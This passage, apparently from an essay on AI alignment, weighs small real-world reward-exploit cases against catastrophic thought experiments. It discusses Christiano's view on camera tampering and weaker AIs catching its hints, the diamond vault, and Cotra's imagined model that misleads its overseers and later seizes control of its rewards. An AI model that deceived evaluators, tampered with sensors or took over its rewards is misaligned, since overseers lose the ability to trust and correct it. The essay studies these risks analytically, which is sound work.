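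The thought experiments end in catastrophe, but nothing comparable happened in the cases. The worst outcomes were things like a failed grasp, an unsuitable television or bad advice to a simulated user. Selection by ratings can explain these outcomes, so they don't show that any of the systems had approval as a goal or would have kept seeking it by other means.

The two kinds of case also differ in what people can see, since any evaluator would object to a permanent grin. Christiano uses this difference in his replies to comments on *What failure looks like*. He thinks developers can probably build systems that avoid killing people by having the systems choose actions for which people would rate the predicted video as acceptable. But he expects the videos to keep looking fine even after things have gone wrong, because the real problem would lie in facts too complicated for people to understand.

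Another commenter, Carl Shulman, reminded Christiano of Christiano's own earlier warning that such a system might tamper with the cameras. Christiano answered that most ways of tampering would involve intermediate stages that gave hints of it, which a weaker AI could recognise and penalise. He thought this protection would eventually fail, but quite late, and his median expectation was that people would solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe. The diamond vault, a thought experiment he helped devise two years later, covers the case where no such hints appear.

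Cotra's essay tries to connect today's small exploits with the catastrophes in the thought experiments. While people control the rewards, her imagined model mostly does what they want and misleads them when that earns more reward. After the company deploys many copies, people understand less of what the copies are doing, and seizing control of the rewards becomes the better strategy. Her scenario requires a system that makes long-term plans, understands its own training and keeps following its strategy in conditions unlike those in training. The robot hand and the shopping assistant needed none of these abilities. They make it more credible that training can reward misleading behaviour, but they provide almost no evidence about whether such behaviour would lead to an attempt to take control.
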